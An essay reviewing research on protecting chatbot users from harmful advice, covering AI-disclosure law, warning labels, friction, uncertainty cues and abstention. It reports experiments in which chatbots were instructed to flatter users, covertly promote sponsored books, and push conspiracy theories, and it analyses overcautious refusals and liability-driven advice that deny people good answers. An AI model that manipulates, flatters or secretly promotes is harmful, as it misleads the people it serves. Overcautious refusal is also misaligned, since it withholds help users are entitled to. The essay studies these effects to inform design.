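Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required the simplest of these protections. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies must tell people this at the start of the first interaction, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The rule also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there.

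Companies must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video. This duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August. The marks help software detect AI content, but they do not warn readers. The law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, does not require a chatbot to reveal who profits from its advice or how often it is wrong, although it leaves other disclosure laws in force.

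The Commission expects the notice to help people calibrate their trust. The best test of whether a label changes a message's influence is the policy-message experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. On average, the messages raised support for a policy by 9.74 points out of 100. This effect was 0.11 points larger with an AI label than with no label (95% interval 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger), so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the message's influence. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with a label crediting a human expert (2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger).

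The comparison with no label matters more for the law, because human-written text would normally carry no label. But 31% of those who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message, so the label could change fewer people's beliefs about who wrote it. The label also described the AI as an expert, which a legal notice would not do. And the messages were not harmful, since they argued for unfamiliar policies, such as paying college athletes, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in them.

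In other experiments, an AI label lowered people's opinion of the advice or its author, but the label may not change what people do. In one described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people who learned that the author was an AI thought it less competent, but their intention to use its advice did not change. In the die-rolling experiments, telling people that the advice came from a machine also made no significant difference to how much they lied.

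### Warning people about a specific fault

A warning can tell people what to watch for, beyond the fact that they are talking to an AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and the other three each saw a different one. The first banner said that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

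The table shows the change each banner caused compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Perceived objectivity | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | under 0.08 either way | under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning about agreement | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Warning about agreement and its harms | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

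The two warnings significantly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, and made them less inclined to use it again. No banner significantly changed how much people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

This evidence shows that the warnings had a small effect at most, which is a slightly weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The researchers decided beforehand that an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations would matter. For people's belief that they were in the right, the 95% intervals for the two warnings include larger improvements, of 0.19 and 0.20. The estimated changes in that belief are also only a little smaller than the changes in perceived objectivity, so the data do not clearly separate an effect on opinion from an effect on influence. The result is firmer for willingness to make amends, where the interval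 for the strongest warning excludes improvements above 0.09.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The warnings did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users and still believe it is right about them.

Warning people that an AI can err may do little to stop them from following its wrong advice, but it may keep some of them from picking up its bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one kind of sample. On those samples, people who had been warned made mistakes 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who had not been warned and 4% for people who worked without the AI. In a later phase, which tested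 whether people had picked up the AI's bias, the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

### Disclosing who profits

Telling investors that a bank might profit from their choice had no clear effect, but that notice did not name the fund the bank wanted to sell. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a more specific disclosure. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

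The last column of the table is a detection score. Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the score is the average share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
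| Chatbot promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% interval from about 12.5 points lower to 1 point higher. Instructing the chatbot to promote the books had raised the share by 34.4 points, so disclosure might have undone as much as a third of that increase, or it might have had no effect. The researchers ran the disclosure test about two weeks after the test without disclosure, so differences between the two groups could have affected the comparison.

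Disclosure did not change how the chatbots argued, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. They promoted sponsored books partly by describing the others briefly or adding caveats about them, which a label on the sponsored book does not reveal. Salvi and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to separate recommendations from commercial aims or limit the persuasive techniques shopping assistants use.

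The harm was mild, because a randomly chosen sponsored book was not necessarily a bad one. Participants who had chosen after active promotion were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs was about 5 percentage points lower. The experiment had no human bookseller, so it does not show whether people would discount a sponsored recommendation more if a person made it.

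### Asking for the user's own answer first

A designer can also have the assistant ask users what they think before it shows its advice, so that they have their own view to compare with it. Agudo and colleagues' experiments on judging defendants support this, since wrong assessments misled people less if they had already made a judgement. According to the review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), such *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation, reduces automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But the review also describes an experiment in which three forcing methods failed when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

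Forming their own answer first also gives people little protection against a persuasive adviser. Jones and colleagues' participants always answered before getting advice, and many still gave up an answer they had been almost certain of.

When an AI's advice is good, people may lose little of its benefit by seeing it after they form their own opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which clinicians diagnosed cases with the AI's opinion given either before or after their own. They scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians using conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher when it came second. The difference between the two was not significant, and its p-value implies a 95% interval from about 8 points in favour of the AI's opinion first to 2 points in favour of it second.

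It is clearer that methods for reducing overreliance demand more effort from users. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective of these methods frustrating or cumbersome. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One made users draft their own reply before it answered, one answered only with questions, and one blurred its text unless the user held down four keys at once. All six increased the workload and the time taken, but also people's sense that the writing was their own. Holding down keys takes effort but no thought about the answer, and Chen and Gero found that friction could get in the way when people put their effort into the interface instead of the task.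 Their study did not test whether friction helps people reject wrong advice.

### Expressing uncertainty and prompting people to check

The most useful test of these protections measures how people respond to good advice as well as bad. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again for a small bonus. On the logic questions, the advice was deliberately wrong about half the time.

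One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth group got an argument but had to work out the final answer themselves. The table covers the logic questions and counts only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
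|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice, though not for the bean jars. A similar reminder made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulations. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears under every answer.

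Highlighting uncertain words reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice, although the fall for right advice was not statistically significant. Taking the estimates at face value, one can work out when highlighting would be worth its cost. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong, and suppose that rejecting one wrong answer is worth as much as accepting one right answer. Highlighting breaks even when

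18 × q = 14 × (1 − q), so q ≈ 44%

Highlighting would do more harm than good if the adviser were better than that. The true threshold is probably higher, because many people who followed a wrong answer had started with a different wrong answer and so lost nothing by switching. None of the three protections significantly changed the share of questions that people got right in the end.

Leaving out the final answer had a clearer drawback in the bean task. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first estimate.

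A chatbot can express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which this made people rely less on an LLM's answers. It also cites research in which questions that prompted people to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. Expressing doubt can steer people away from wrong answers without also making them discount right ones, but only if the model is less sure when it is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes English-language models as less accurate when they use words of certainty. Training can encourage this pattern because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes.

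Citing sources lets people check an answer, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which sources helped people reject an LLM's wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors who were initially wrong adopted the model's right answer 77% of the time when they thought a cited source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But doctors who were initially right switched to a wrong answer 65% of the time when they saw support in a source, and 8% of the time otherwise. These figures don't prove that the citations misled them, because the doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously.

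### Withholding an answer

An assistant that withholds advice cannot mislead anyone with it, but withholding it may affect how people treat the assistant's other answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. The AI gave one group a recommendation every time, but showed the other group "No advice available" for two decisions. The second group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but the researchers had picked the two decisions at random. Both groups received good advice on the last two decisions.

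| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| High (top 30%) | 38.2% followed it | 53.3% followed it |
| Lower | 73.4% followed it | 68.1% followed it |

Withholding advice made self-rated experts more receptive to later advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think experts find it tiring to weigh up advice on every decision. Receptiveness fell by 5.3 points among everyone else, but the fall was not statistically significant. That group was about three times as large, so the two changes roughly cancel out, and there is no sign that occasionally withholding advice reduces trust overall.

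Accepting more of the AI's advice did not always improve decisions, because each problem had two good answers and the AI often recommended switching from one to the other. The AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment measured a side effect of withholding advice but not how much withholding it protects people. People may also react more strongly when an AI refuses a harmful request than when it lacks an answer. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which safety refusals frustrated users, but note that these studies did not measure whether people followed the system's later advice.

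When GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, people ended up believing them less. But the model also offered corrections, so the result supports refusing with a correction more than refusing alone.

### Changing what the chatbot recommends

An assistant can offer a safer alternative that still meets the user's need. It might have served the man who poisoned himself with bromide better by asking why he wanted to replace chloride, or by warning him not to eat the substitute. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

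Reducing sycophancy appears to have a much larger effect than warning people about it. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the affirming chatbot raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.04 points compared with a less affirming one. Ibrahim and colleagues used almost the same conversations, and their strongest warning lowered that rating by 0.09 standard deviations. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the warning lowered them by 0.14 points, roughly an eighth of the effect of changing the chatbot.

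Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could present several perspectives or ask questions before it takes a side, but they did not test either. Companies have a reason to hesitate, because users prefer chatbots that affirm them.

Developers publish policies on which requests their models should refuse, but a policy protects people only as far as the model follows it, and GPT-4o's standard safeguards did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories. A policy may also reflect the developer's worries more than the user's needs. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large Chinese public hospital, where some patients could consult a chatbot before their visit. Only 17% of patients with access used it. The chatbot's advice leaned in a direction that the researchers link to developers' fear of liability, and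 patients' care shifted in the same direction. This is good evidence that a developer's choices about advice can affect real medical decisions.

### An illustrative calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows why the frequency of harmful advice matters so much. The figures here are illustrations, not estimates:

people who follow harmful advice = conversations × share with harmful advice × share who comply

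Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and gives harmful advice in 1% of them, and 40% of the people who receive it follow it.

| Situation | Harmful advice given | Share who comply | People who follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| People discount the advice by five points | 10,000 | 35% | 3,500 |
| Designers halve the rate of harmful advice | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 |

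Compliance would have to fall to 20% for discounting alone to match the last row. Halving the rate of harmful advice could also make people less watchful, but compliance would have to double to 80% to cancel the whole benefit.

A general discount also affects the other 990,000 conversations. If it also makes people five percentage points less likely to follow good advice, 49,500 fewer people follow it, which is 99 times the 500 people it stops from following harmful advice. The discount could still be worthwhile if the harm is a fatal overdose and the benefit is a slightly better recipe, but not if the two are similar in size.

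Refusals also keep some people from following good advice. Suppose a filter halves the rate of harmful advice but also blocks 2% of good answers. If compliance is again 40%, the filter stops 2,000 people from following harmful advice, but it blocks 19,800 good answers, which 7,920 people would have followed. About four people therefore miss out on good advice for each person protected. If the filter blocked only 0.5% of good answers, about one person would miss out for each person protected.

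### Can designers rely on users to be sceptical?

The argument against relying on users' scepticism is that it would have to be strong enough to change what they do and selective enough that they still follow good advice. Labels and warnings have not reliably changed what people do, and most forms of friction have not made them selective. Feedback can make people more selective, but chatbot users seldom learn whether the advice was right. Designers also decide the chatbot's goals, while users have to infer them from the conversation. On this view, those who shape the advice are mainly responsible for preventing harm.

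A critic can reply that heavy caution can also harm people. Someone whose chatbot refuses to discuss a drug interaction may take both drugs anyway, or ask an anonymous forum. The relevant comparison is with the source people would use instead. If that source is worse, a refusal can increase harm while making the chatbot's record look better.

The strength of this reply depends on the kind of harm. It is a weak objection to rules that stop a chatbot from steering people towards a sponsor's product. The model that promoted the worse investment fund could identify the better one, so investors would have lost nothing by getting honest advice. Users who get less flattery about a quarrel also still get an answer, though perhaps a less welcome one.

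The reply is stronger for medical questions, where the same information can help one person and injure another. Even there, the alternative may not be worse. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who used their normal sources did no worse than those who consulted a chatbot, though the chatbots date from 2024 and many people in the control group could use a good public health website. A refusal might do little harm if it sent someone to such a site, but it could leave a person without reliable alternatives worse off. A test of refusals would therefore need to record where people went after the conversation and what they did.
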